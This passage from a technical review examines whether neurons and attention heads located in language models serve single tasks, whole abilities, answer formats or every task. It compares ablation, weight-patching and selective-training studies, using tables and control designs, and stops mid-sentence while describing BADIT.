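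The way the pairs differ could also create overlap. In three of the four logic tasks, one version of the question asks which conclusion is right and the other asks which is wrong. A neuron that responds to this word could score highly on all three tasks even if it plays no part in logic. Seven physical tasks and three social tasks also share a template with two solved examples, which may help explain why physical reasoning overlaps the most with other domains. But wording would not easily explain why arithmetic problems in digits and in words used many of the same neurons, since both the questions and the answers look different.

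### Near tasks and far tasks

Han and colleagues selected each set of neurons from a single task, and the sets still affected other tasks in the same domain. An edit can therefore affect tasks outside its own dataset even without ability-level localisation. Whether an edit affects another task may depend more on how similar that task is to the original than on which of the two methods selected the neurons.

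Pooling scores across tasks might still select neurons that carry over better. Two formal reasoning tasks share only about a quarter of their top neurons, so a pooled set could be quite different from a single-task set. Han and colleagues could have checked whether pooling helps by averaging the scores from 19 formal reasoning tasks and testing the selected neurons on the twentieth.

They averaged scores within domains once, for a demonstration. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, and zeroed the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right without the language neurons, and wrote grammatically but drew wrong conclusions without the physical reasoning neurons. This illustrates nicely what ability-level edits might do, but it is a single question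 with no single-task edit for comparison.

Some pairs of tasks within a domain are also more alike than others. Adding two numbers and adding three are almost the same task, while addition and list indexing are much less similar, and a domain average combines both kinds of pair. The language domain has a similar mixture, since five of its eight tasks concern grammatical agreement. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) located units for 67 points of English grammar in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement share units. They also found that, among 57 languages, those with more similar structures share more units for subject–verb agreement. This suggests that sharing declines gradually as tasks become less similar, rather than dropping at a sharp boundary.

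Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found a similar gradient with a different method. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carry values from an alternative input. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap (Jaccard index) of 43%. The average overlap was 27% among three tasks that involve tracking people or objects, and the median for all pairs of tasks was 11%.

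The broader grouping was much less clear. Circuits for the five tasks that tested grammar, word forms and word meanings had a median overlap of 15% with each other. Their overlap with circuits for tasks that require reasoning or facts was only slightly lower, at 11%.

But the two groups of tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. A circuit for a language task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another language task. When the two tasks came from different groups, the median was only 1% in one direction and 5% in the other. Overlap counts every connection equally, but performance depends mostly on the essential ones, so low overlap is poor evidence that an edit won't carry over. Still, if all the language tasks shared one mechanism, a circuit for one should recover far more than 11% of the performance on another.

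It is harder to judge how closely tasks are related in real benchmarks. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* compares legal questions from China, the United States and Switzerland with four other tasks. In five of the seven models, the neurons for the three legal tasks overlapped relatively strongly. In three of those models, ablating one legal task's neurons also tended to harm performance on the other two, though only weakly.

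That could mean the models have neurons for legal reasoning across countries and languages. However, in four models the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medical questions and physical common sense. All of these tasks are multiple-choice, so answer format may explain much of the overlap. The harm is also hard to interpret, because some models could barely do the tasks as posed. GPT-OSS-20B scored 6% on the Chinese legal questions before any edit and 18% after random neurons were ablated.

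### Six ways to follow an instruction

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six tasks that all seem to require the same ability, following instructions. The tasks were to avoid commas, write in capital letters, add a title, write several sections, highlight sections, and use quotation marks.

They compared a base model with a version of it that had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask. The two versions have the same architecture but different weights. For each task, Sun and colleagues took the tuned model's average hidden state with the instruction and subtracted the average without it. The result is a direction that represents the instruction inside the model. They then copied one neuron's weights from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much closer the base model's hidden state came to that direction:

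Score = (similarity after copying − similarity before) / (similarity in the tuned model − similarity before)

A score of 1 means that copying this one neuron closes the whole gap. Testing every neuron took about 25 hours per task in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 20 days in Llama 2 13B, so the researchers mostly used a gradient-based estimate. On average, the estimate found 80% of the true top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest.

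All six tasks had a similar overall organisation. Neurons in early layers contained much of what tuning had added, attention heads in the middle layers gathered and passed on this information, and later neurons turned it into text. But the tasks shared few of their top neurons or heads. Sun and colleagues also copied the top 2,000 earlier-layer neurons for one task into the base model and tested the edited model on all six. Performance usually improved most on the task the neurons came from, and improved somewhat on the others.

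This result and Han and colleagues' seem to conflict, perhaps because the two teams made different comparisons. Han and colleagues compared related tasks with unrelated ones and left out the effect of a task's neurons on the task itself. Sun and colleagues compared a task with related ones, all within instruction following. Both results could hold in the same model if a task's neurons affect that task most, related tasks less, and unrelated tasks very little.

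Weight patching can also miss shared neurons. If tuning left a neuron unchanged, copying its weights has no effect, even if both models depend on it. The base model may already have had neurons for following instructions in general. Weight patching would then find only what tuning added for each kind of instruction.

The six tasks may not be closely related either. Avoiding commas and writing in capitals are both instructions, but they constrain the text in very different ways. The six may also not be typical, because Sun and colleagues chose them after the other tasks in their benchmark, IFEval, produced directions too weak to use. Their results are a reason not to assume that an edit will carry over to every task under the same label.

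### Clear language units, uncertain reasoning units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, tried to locate whole abilities directly. They borrowed tests that neuroscientists use to find brain regions by comparing activity on two kinds of text. To find language units, they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, and selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most consistently between the two. Their units are single numbers in the hidden state after each layer, not feed-forward neurons.

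The language units mattered in all ten models tested. Removing only the top 0.125% of them lowered performance on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the top 1% removed, models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" sensibly. The texts used to select the units came from none of the benchmarks, so the edit carried over to unseen tasks.

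The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy arithmetic problems. They expected removing these units to do the most damage on the hardest questions in MATH, and this happened clearly in three of the ten models. To find social reasoning units, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs, maps or signs. Removing these units had the expected effect in four models.

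An edit based on a test designed around an ability may therefore not carry over to other tasks that use that ability. Han and colleagues' single-task neurons affected other formal reasoning tasks more reliably than these reasoning units affected MATH. But the two studies differ in so many ways that this comparison is only weak evidence about single-task and ability-level localisation in general.

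Hanna and colleagues also question the language result. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a method based on differences in activation is likely to select them. Even rounding their values can badly damage a model. The units that AlKhamissi and colleagues removed may therefore have been essential for everything, not just language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't understand questions on any subject. By contrast, removing Han and colleagues' language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point.

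### Why the studies differ

The studies look for different things, and many of their disagreements follow from that.

| Study | Units | What is compared to find them | Size of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | Two problems that differ in one detail | 24 to 123 billion |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between components | Two problems that differ in one detail | 2 to 8 billion |
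| Sun and colleagues | Weights of neurons and attention heads | A base model and its tuned version | 3 to 13 billion |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Numbers in the hidden state | Two kinds of text | Up to 13 billion |

The choice of inputs to compare matters most for language. "The actresses" and "The actress" differ only in number, so comparing them cancels out the neurons for reading English in general and leaves those for agreement. Sentences and lists of made-up words differ in grammar, meaning and familiarity, so units selected by comparing them include much of what a model needs to understand any prompt. That would explain why removing these units severely impairs performance on every task.

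Specialisation may also be harder to detect in units larger than a neuron. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* concludes that language models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems and instead form clusters of modules with distributed skills. Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains in the same layers. A module containing many such neurons would seem to serve several abilities even if each neuron served only one.

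The number of selected units might explain much of the difference between Han and colleagues' results and Hanna and colleagues'. The two studies shared some language tasks and found fairly similar overlap among them, 9.9% and 15%. They differ mainly on the overlap between language tasks and unrelated tasks, which was 1.0% for Han and colleagues and 11% for Hanna and colleagues. Han and colleagues selected 0.1% of neurons, while Hanna and colleagues' circuits contained 0.7% of all connections for subject–verb agreement and 3% for a task about coloured objects. When Han and colleagues selected 5% of neurons instead, their overlap across domains rose to 10.2%, close to Hanna and colleagues' 11%. Connections and neurons aren't directly comparable, so this is only a partial explanation.

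The effect of model size is harder to assess. The smaller models generally gave less clear results, perhaps because models develop separate mechanisms for reasoning only as they become good at it. But Han and colleagues' six models showed no clear trend with size. Misleading values did 6.1 times as much damage within domains as across them in the smallest model, 12.3 times as much in one with 32 billion parameters, and 8.5 times as much in the largest. Hanna and colleagues' models were also good at most of their tasks, so lack of ability can't explain the high overlap they showed between unrelated tasks. Repeating Han and colleagues' experiment on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using only tasks those models can do, would separate the effect of size from that of method.

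## Separating what one ability needs from what every task needs

Suppose removing some neurons lowers a model's score on two maths datasets. The neurons may be used specifically for maths, or they may do something the model needs for any task, such as keeping its text coherent. In the second case, the edit will carry over to every unseen maths problem, but only because it damages the model's general abilities. A third kind of neuron handles an answer format and matters in any task that uses that format. Li and colleagues' common neurons, which affected all four of their multiple-choice tasks, could be any of these kinds.

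Pooling maths datasets doesn't filter out general neurons, so researchers also have to test the edit on tasks outside maths. The choice of those tasks can change the conclusion, and the best evidence for this comes from attention heads.

### Switching off random groups of heads

Bair and colleagues looked for the five heads that matter most for a task. Testing every head of Llama 3.1 8B separately takes 1,024 evaluations of the model. Picking five heads in turn, and testing all the others again after each pick, takes 5,120. Bair and colleagues managed with 100, by switching off about 20 random heads at a time and measuring accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems. They modelled the result of each run as

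accuracy in run i = b + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ·xⱼ + error

where b is the accuracy with every head on, Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was off in run i and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the effect of removing head j. With 100 equations and 1,024 unknowns, infinitely many solutions fit the data. A method called Lasso picks the one that minimises

(1/2M) × (sum of squared errors) + λ × Σⱼ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of runs and λ is 0.01. The second term penalises every effect that isn't zero, so the solution attributes the changes in accuracy to a few heads. This works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

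Each head was off in about two of the 100 runs. If accuracy dropped sharply in both, that head may be the cause, but another head could have been off in the same two runs. The chance of this is only 1 in 4,950 for any given head, but nearly one in five for at least one of the other 1,023. So the method is fast but noisy, and on average it found only one of the two heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues tested every head separately.

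The table shows how many percentage points three Llama models lost without the five heads found on GSM8K. Arithmetic is a set of bare calculations, and the general benchmarks are HellaSwag, BoolQ (yes/no questions), ARC and MMLU.

| Model | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks | Heads also found on Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 60.2 | 1.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 53.6 | 1.3 | 2 of 5 |
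| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 of 5 |

In the largest model, the edit lowered scores more on the unseen dataset than on the one used to find the heads. The effect also carried over in the other direction. Removing the heads found on Arithmetic lowered scores by 67.2 points on Arithmetic, 37.2 on GSM8K and only 0.2 on the general benchmarks. Removing the heads found on MBPP, a set of programming problems, lowered scores by 11.7 points on MBPP and 15.9 on HumanEval.

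Bair and colleagues conclude that task-specific heads aren't tied to individual datasets. The 1B model is an exception. Without the five heads, it lost most of its accuracy on GSM8K but could still do the bare calculations. Its GSM8K heads may be needed for something that only the word problems require, such as following a story or writing out a solution.

Transfer in the larger models probably depends on the two heads that both datasets identified. Removing these two heads from the 8B model lowered its GSM8K score by about 35 points. Earlier research on arithmetic identified the same heads and found that one attends mainly to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. A model needs to attend to both numbers in any calculation, whether or not it is part of a word problem.

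Removing five random heads from the 8B model lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points, with a standard deviation almost as large, and had little effect on the other benchmarks. This random-removal control has to be run on each model separately. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads with a supposed role in logic hurt Qwen3 much more than removing other heads did, whereas Mistral's accuracy fell sharply either way.

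### Heads that most tasks need

Bair and colleagues say that their method typically finds heads that affect only one task, even though it doesn't look for them. The regression indeed doesn't select for specificity, but the method sometimes also returned what they call universal heads, which damage many tasks at once. They filtered these out before testing the rest, which partly explains the small loss on general benchmarks.

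The filter matters because universal heads can look like excellent maths heads. Removing head 31 in the second layer of the 8B model (L1H31, with layers numbered from zero) lowered accuracy by 77.2 points on GSM8K, to 1.3%, and by 85.3 points on Arithmetic, to 0%. It also lowered accuracy by 47.8 points on HellaSwag and by 68.3 on HumanEval, where the model then solved no problems. But MMLU fell by only 0.2 points, so a researcher who used it as the only unrelated task would wrongly conclude that this head contains the model's mathematical ability.

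The outputs also show that the model has lost something more basic than mathematical ability. Without L1H29, a universal head in the same layer, the 8B model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. For every MBPP problem, it wrote the same function, which tests whether a number is prime. On HumanEval it produced a string of backticks, the character that marks the start of a block of code. A model that had lost only its mathematical ability would still write the right kind of program.

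"Universal" is a slight exaggeration. Without L1H29, the 8B model was still as good at finding rhymes and listing swear words. In Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the one universal head lowered scores by 19.7 points on maths and 44.5 on code, but by only 1.9 on the general benchmarks. Removing some of the heads classed as code-specific in other models lowered general scores by more than that. Maths and code both require long, structured answers, so this head may help the model write them.

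### Heads for the answer format

In the two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues looked for heads that matter for WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They found the same one or two heads for all three subjects. Removing one of them reduced scores on both WMDP and MMLU to roughly the level of guessing and left scores on other tasks almost unchanged. They suggest that small models rely on heads that handle knowledge-based multiple-choice questions in general.

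Their results for individual heads support an explanation based on format rather than knowledge. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing a single head from Llama 3.2 3B.

| Head removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H14 (multiple-choice) | −36.7 | −1.5 | +0.4 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| L0H23 (universal) | −0.3 | −37.6 | −1.7 | −2.9 | −34.8 |
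| L1H23 (universal) | −35.6 | −42.3 | −21.7 | −64.4 | −46.2 |

L0H14 is essential for MMLU but not for ARC, although both include school science questions. The usual evaluation software has the model choose a letter on MMLU and WMDP, but compares the probabilities of the answers' full text on ARC and HellaSwag. If Bair and colleagues used those settings, L0H14 probably helps the model connect an answer with its letter. L0H23 is essential for HellaSwag but not for MMLU, so testing on only one of those benchmarks would have missed one of the two heads.

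They found no such multiple-choice head in the 8B model. However, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few heads from a cut-down version of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its MMLU score to the level of random guessing but left its scores on knowledge benchmarks intact. The full model may have spare heads that can do the same job, and a search that adds up each head's separate effect would miss them.

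Format heads also generalise across datasets. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) used one set of questions about images to identify heads that attend strongly to option labels. On a second set, the same heads again attended more decisively when the options had the kinds of label that gave higher accuracy. So a head that carries over to a new dataset is not, by that fact alone, shown to serve an ability.

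### Whether abilities are in heads rather than neurons

Bair and colleagues claim that capabilities are localised "to sparse sets of attention heads rather than individual neurons". Their experiments support the claim about heads, but they report no experiment on neurons. Five of 1,024 heads is 0.5%, a larger share than the 0.1% of neurons that Han and colleagues edited, so the heads aren't sparser by that measure.

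The two findings are also compatible. A head that attends to the first number in a calculation passes it on to later layers, where neurons may use it to work out the answer. Removing the head would then disable those neurons too. To find out whether heads or neurons are more specific, one would have to remove each separately from the same model, in amounts that reduce GSM8K performance equally, and compare the damage to other tasks.

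### Keystone neurons

Zeroing a very small set of neurons can also break a model. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) count every row or column of the feed-forward and attention weight matrices as a neuron. They gave each model four prompts: an exam question, a maths problem, a request for code, and a word problem in Chinese. They kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four, then zeroed a growing share of these until the model stopped working. They call the resulting set keystone neurons.

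Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 90 keystone neurons, or 0.0072% of its neurons. Without them, it scored zero on all four benchmarks that supplied the prompts. The other 18 models tested also scored zero without theirs. Removing neurons at random brought Llama's scores to zero only after about 144,000 were gone, or nearly 10% of the total. Removing 90 neurons with unusually large weights lowered its MMLU score only from 71.3% to 67.6%.

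Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so the models must have stopped giving recognisable answers. Most of them had also become very bad at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity (lower is better). Llama's perplexity rose from 11.8 to 522. Qwen3-8B's rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 on the same text, but its score on every benchmark still fell to zero. Removing a random 1% of Llama's neurons raised its perplexity to 19.0, and it still scored 49.7% on MMLU. Nearly normal perplexity is therefore weak evidence that an edit has left the rest of the model intact.

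Keystone neurons are also very stable. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five different groups of prompts, the average overlap (Jaccard index) between the resulting sets ranged from 74% to 97%, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues found similar agreement between two halves of a dataset. Neurons that turn up in repeated searches may therefore simply be the ones the model needs for every task.

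Holding these neurons at their average values, or at their values on the first word of an answer, also reduced every score to zero. This suggests that the rest of the network relies on more than a constant signal from them, even though their activations are large and vary relatively little.

Ji and colleagues also trained only the keystone neurons, on 10,000 maths problems. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.3% to 50.3%, compared with 45.0% when they trained the whole model. Code scores rose from 24.6% to 33.9% and MMLU scores from 41.1% to 44.8%, so training general neurons on one subject can improve others. In the 8B model, GSM8K accuracy rose only from 83.4% to 84.3%, but full training lowered it to 70.1%. These comparisons don't include training an equal number of random neurons, so we can't tell from them whether the choice of neurons matters or whether training so few weights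 is enough to prevent the damage.

Qin and colleagues (2026) report a similar collapse in a model with 72 billion parameters in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*. Removing part of the critical set of neurons had little effect, but the model suddenly broke down when they removed all of it. This is a problem for any method that scores neurons one at a time and adds up the effects. It also means that a slightly larger edit could suddenly seem to carry over to every task because it happens to cover the whole of such a set.

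### Shared neurons in vision-language models

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, sort neurons by how many tasks need them. They studied two models that take images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four tasks: answering a question about a photograph, transcribing the text in it, writing a caption, and judging which captions fit it. All four tasks use the same 12,000 photographs but differ in their instructions and required answers.

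Their method, HONES, first finds the 25 or 30 heads that a task depends on most. It then estimates how strongly each neuron pushes the model towards the right answer, by multiplying its activation by the match between its output weights and the answer's words. Finally it disrupts the heads one by one and measures how much of that push disappears:

Score = Σₕ wₕ × average of max(0, c − cₕ)

Here c is the neuron's push in the intact model, cₕ is its push with head h disrupted, and wₕ is that head's share of the total importance. A neuron scores highly only if it pushes the model toward the right answer and depends on the heads that matter for the task. Removing the top 1% of neurons for each task lowered performance by an average of 18.4% in LLaVA, compared with 1.2% for random neurons.

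Wang and colleagues then grouped these neurons by how many of the four tasks they were important for. The table shows the relative loss in Qwen2.5-VL. For neurons shared by two or three tasks, it gives the combination that did the most damage.

| Neurons removed | Questions | Transcription | Captions | Caption matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important for this task only | 14.8% | 9.2% | 7.4% | 1.8% |
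| Shared by two tasks | 26.0% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Shared by three tasks | 5.2% | 5.8% | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| Shared by all four | 4.1% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Random | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The neurons shared by all four tasks were never the most damaging, which seems to contradict the findings on keystone neurons. The scoring probably explains the difference. A neuron can keep the output coherent without favouring the right answer over a wrong one, so HONES may never select it. The groups also differ in size, and the random set matches only the most damaging shared group, so the table can't show which kind of neuron matters most individually.

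These groups depend on the data. Captioning suffered most from removing the neurons it shares with both question answering and transcription. All the photographs contained text, so Wang and colleagues covered the text and repeated the test. The loss from removing this group fell from 16.1% to 7.7%, while the loss from removing the neurons that captioning shares only with question answering rose from 6.1% to 13.3%. The same reversal occurred in LLaVA. The apparent link between writing captions and reading text therefore came largely from the choice of photographs.

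They also looked at which words each group of neurons makes more likely, using one example per task in LLaVA. The neurons specific to caption matching promoted "Yes", "True" and "Match", and those specific to transcription promoted words from the instruction, such as "transcribe". The neurons that caption matching shares with questions promoted "trains" and "tracks", which were in the picture. Four examples are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that neurons specific to one task often serve its format, while neurons shared by a few related tasks contribute more to solving the task.

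It is less clear whether the shared groups matter on new datasets. Wang and colleagues report large losses on three of them, with 36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35% for the four tasks. But these are exactly the losses they report for removing Qwen2.5-VL's entire top 1% on the original data, which suggests a copying error. Some separate evidence comes from strengthening neurons. Wang and colleagues learned a multiplier for each of a set of neurons from the shared groups whose removal did the most damage, then used the same multipliers on the new datasets. The average score rose from 0.510 to 0.515 in LLaVA and from 0.570 to 0.573 in Qwen. These gains are consistent but tiny, and they report no comparison with strengthening task-specific neurons.

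### An overlap that could mean three things

*SelectInfer* also distinguishes task-specific neurons from general ones. As evidence for task-specific neurons, it reports that the most active 40% of neurons for different tasks overlap by only 24% to 26%. The paper doesn't define how it measures overlap, so this figure can be read in several ways.

| What the percentage might measure | Expected by chance | What 24–26% would mean |
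|---|---|---|
| Share of one set | 40% | Far less overlap than chance |
| Jaccard index | 25% | About as much as chance |
| Share of all neurons in the layer | 16% | Clearly more than chance |

On the second reading, knowing which neurons are active for one task wouldn't help predict which are active for another, so there would be no sign of general neurons. Yet the same paper reports an overlap of 68% to 72% for what seems to be the same comparison, and uses it as evidence that a stable core of neurons is active on every task. That figure is above chance on any of the three measures. The two results are closest on the third reading, since 68% to 72% of a set that contains 40% of the neurons is 27% to 29% of all neurons. If the third reading is correct, both figures are evidence of general neurons, and the lower one doesn't show that tasks use separate sets.

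The selection method would also put general neurons in the task-specific group, because *SelectInfer* ranks neurons by total activity over several datasets for the same task and doesn't subtract their activity on other tasks. This is fine for running a model on a small device, where general neurons are the most important to keep. But it means that we can't infer much about what the neurons are for from the "task-specific" label.

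### Which controls tell them apart

Suppose someone uses a maths dataset to find neurons or attention heads, then removes them. Two tests can separate the main possibilities. One uses maths problems with a different answer format, and the other uses an unrelated subject with the original format.

| What the removed units serve | Maths, new format | Other subject, same format |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Falls | Stays the same |
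| The answer format | Stays the same | Falls |
| Every task | Falls | Falls |
| Only the original dataset | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Neither test is enough on its own. A second maths dataset in the original format would be an even weaker test, because the score would fall whether the units are needed for maths, for the format or for every task. Huang and colleagues' transfer from GSM8K to Meta_Math has this weakness.

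Testing an unrelated subject in a different format isn't enough either, as L1H31 shows. Bair and colleagues' model writes out its solutions on GSM8K but not on MMLU, so MMLU changes both the subject and the format. Writing code would have been a better control for the format, and testing it showed that the head isn't specific to math. Using several unrelated tasks is also safer, since nobody knows in advance which requirements they share.

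By this standard, the best result on heads comes from those found on Arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. Bair and colleagues list Arithmetic with the multiple-choice benchmarks, where the model doesn't write out a solution. Removing the heads found on Arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which has a different format, and barely changed accuracy on the general benchmarks, which have a similar one. This is good evidence that the model has heads that serve arithmetic. Among the studies of neurons, Han and colleagues' comes closest to meeting the standard because it tests many related and unrelated tasks, though it doesn't vary format and subject separately.

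Real edits usually remove a mixture of units, so both scores may fall by different amounts. Reading the outputs helps to explain these losses. A researcher could count how often the edited model answers in the required form, and measure accuracy only on those answers. If the model still answers every question but gets more of the sums wrong, it has probably lost some arithmetic. If it repeats a sentence or never picks an option, its lower maths score is almost no evidence about its maths ability.

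## Strengthening a task or an ability, and what carries over

Most of the experiments so far damaged a model. Damage can show that a model depends on a neuron, but people who look for ability neurons usually want to improve the model. Strengthening a neuron that the model depends on may not help, because that neuron may already work well.

Suppose a model solves a word problem only if it understands the story, chooses the right operations and calculates correctly. If it manages these steps with independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, its accuracy is

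0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 43%

Disabling any one of the three steps removes all 43 points, so they would rank equally under ablation. But making calculation perfect would add only 2 points, while making the choice of operations perfect would add 43.

The benefit of an edit can also differ a lot between tasks. An edit that halves this model's calculation errors raises its accuracy on word problems by 1 point. On long multiplication, the same model might calculate correctly only 40% of the time but have no trouble with the other steps, and the edit would then raise accuracy by 30 points. So an edit that barely helps on the dataset used to find the neurons could help a great deal on other tasks, and the reverse is just as possible.

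Improvement is also harder to produce. Almost any wrong value for an important neuron will spoil the answer, but helping requires a value that suits the problem. Song and colleagues cut a model's accuracy by three-quarters by inhibiting the located neurons, but amplifying the same neurons slightly lowered average accuracy. Li and colleagues did get gains with NeuronLLM, though they picked the best mix of good and bad neurons for each task. Training finds suitable values by fitting them to the examples.

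### Training only a task's own neurons

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, trained task-specific neurons in Llama 2-7B and the open multilingual model Bloom-7B1. They used six pairs of datasets, one pair for each task. Three are classification tasks, in which the model judges the sentiment of reviews, whether two texts mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. In the other three, the model writes summaries, questions, or sentences that describe given data.

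They score a neuron by

|a × ∂L/∂a|

where a is its activation and L is the model's error on the task. This amounts to attribution patching with zero as the alternative value, and the absolute value lets in neurons that hinder the task along with those that help. Leng and Xiong keep the top 10% for each task, a hundred times the share that Han and colleagues used.

The table shows their results for Llama 2-7B, averaged over the six datasets of each type. ROUGE-L measures how closely a text matches a reference text.

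| Edit | Classification (accuracy) | Writing (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on all tasks, no edit | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| Same model, random 10% of neurons off | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| Same model, the task's own 10% off | 76.0 | 32.0 |
| Model before any training | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Random 10% trained | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| The task's own 10% trained | 83.2 | 37.0 |

The choice of neurons mattered much more for training than for removal. Training a task's own neurons raised classification accuracy by 29.9 points, compared with 1.5 for random ones. The gain from random neurons is surprisingly small, since a tenth of Llama 2-7B's neurons have over 400 million weights, which should be plenty for learning to choose between two or three labels. As with the neurons located on GSM8K, a higher learning rate for the random ones might have narrowed the gap.

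### Overlap between tasks and generalisation

Leng and Xiong then trained the model on one dataset from each classification pair and tested it on the other three. They did the same with the writing tasks, and also tested each trained model on tasks of the other type. They varied the share of neurons selected for each task from 10% to 100%.

On the datasets used for training, performance peaked when Leng and Xiong trained 70% of the neurons for classification and 50% for writing, then declined. They attribute the decline to interference between tasks, because the decline disappeared when they trained a separate model for each task. On the unseen datasets, performance kept rising as they trained more neurons. The overlap between the neurons for the training tasks and those for the test tasks also rose, and they conclude that more overlap leads to better generalisation.

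However, larger sets overlap more by chance. The Jaccard index here compares the combined neurons of three training tasks with those of three test tasks. If each task's 10% of neurons were chosen at random, each combined set would contain 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of all neurons, and the expected index would be 0.271/(2 − 0.271) = 15.7%.

| Neurons selected per task | Classification training and test tasks | Classification training, writing test tasks | Expected from random sets |
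|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.8% | 12.9% | 15.7% |
| 30% | 53.9% | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| 50% | 84.5% | 71.5% | 77.8% |
| 70% | 96.2% | 83.5% | 94.7% |

The baseline in the last column is probably somewhat too high, because three similar tasks share neurons and so their combined set is smaller. Even so, most of the rise from 20.8% to 96.2% comes from selecting more neurons, which also increases the number of trainable weights.

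Overlap also doesn't predict one of the results. Training on classification didn't help with writing, whatever share of neurons was trained, even though the overlap rose from 12.9% to 83.5%. Training on writing did help with classification, with nearly the same overlap (11.8% to 81.8%). Leng and Xiong acknowledge that overlap doesn't guarantee generalisation and suggest that writing is harder to improve.

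They ran a better test of causation by keeping the number of trained neurons fixed and varying how many of them belonged to the test tasks. The table shows the results for training 10% of the neurons. The scores before training are averages of the paper's figures for the three test datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | 10% overlap with test tasks' neurons | 100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
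| Classification | Other classification | 52.4 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Writing | Classification | 52.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| Writing | Other writing | 15.3 | 31.6 | 33.1 |

More overlap raised the score for all three combinations, and also when 30% or 50% of the neurons were trained, with total gains of 1.3 to 2.8 points. Because this comes from an experiment, it is decent evidence that the choice of neurons causally affects generalisation. Training 10% of the neurons with 70% overlap gave slightly better classification than training 30% with 10% overlap (82.0 against 81.4).

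The overlap between the trained neurons and those of the test datasets has only a small effect. The model gained 28 points on unseen classification datasets when few of the trained neurons belonged to those datasets, and 30 points when all of the trained neurons did. Training on writing tasks gave nearly the same classification accuracy as training on classification, so most of the improvement can't come from an ability such as recognising paraphrases. The model may mainly have learned to follow instructions, since before training it did no better than guessing on two of the three test datasets.

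The result is also hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where training random neurons barely improved performance even on the trained tasks. Perhaps the neurons that didn't belong to the test tasks came mostly from the training tasks' sets, but the description of the procedure neither confirms this nor rules it out. The finding also can't be used to prepare a model for an unseen task, because identifying the test task's neurons requires data from that task.

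As a second kind of evidence, Leng and Xiong fully trained six models, one per training dataset, and measured how similar the weights of the training task's neurons were to those of each test task's neurons. Similarity correlated strongly with the test score, at 0.79 to 0.97 depending on the test dataset. But each correlation is based on six models, three trained on classification and three on writing. If similarity only distinguished these two groups and was unrelated to the order of scores within them, the rank correlation would average 0.77. The reported rank correlations range from 0.71 to 0.83. The finding therefore shows little more than that models trained on one type of task tend to do better on that type.

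The more practical benefit of task-specific neurons may be that training them does less harm to other tasks. When Leng and Xiong trained all of Llama 2-7B on eight classification tasks in turn, its final average accuracy was 34.6%, because it had lost much of its ability on the earlier tasks. Training only each task's own neurons gave an average of 70.0%, compared with 71.6% for O-LoRA, which confines each task's weight changes to a different direction, and 84.5% for eight separate models. Leng and Xiong didn't try training a different random set of neurons for each task, which might also have reduced the loss.

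### Training abilities instead of tasks

*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* argues that Leng and Xiong's approach can't fully prevent interference, because tasks share most of their active neurons. Its alternative, BADIT, separates abilities rather than tasks. The idea came from neurons that are active together on many tasks, but BADIT doesn't train those neurons or use them to define the abilities.

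It starts from singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices ordered by size. BADIT divides the largest of these into K groups and freezes the rest:

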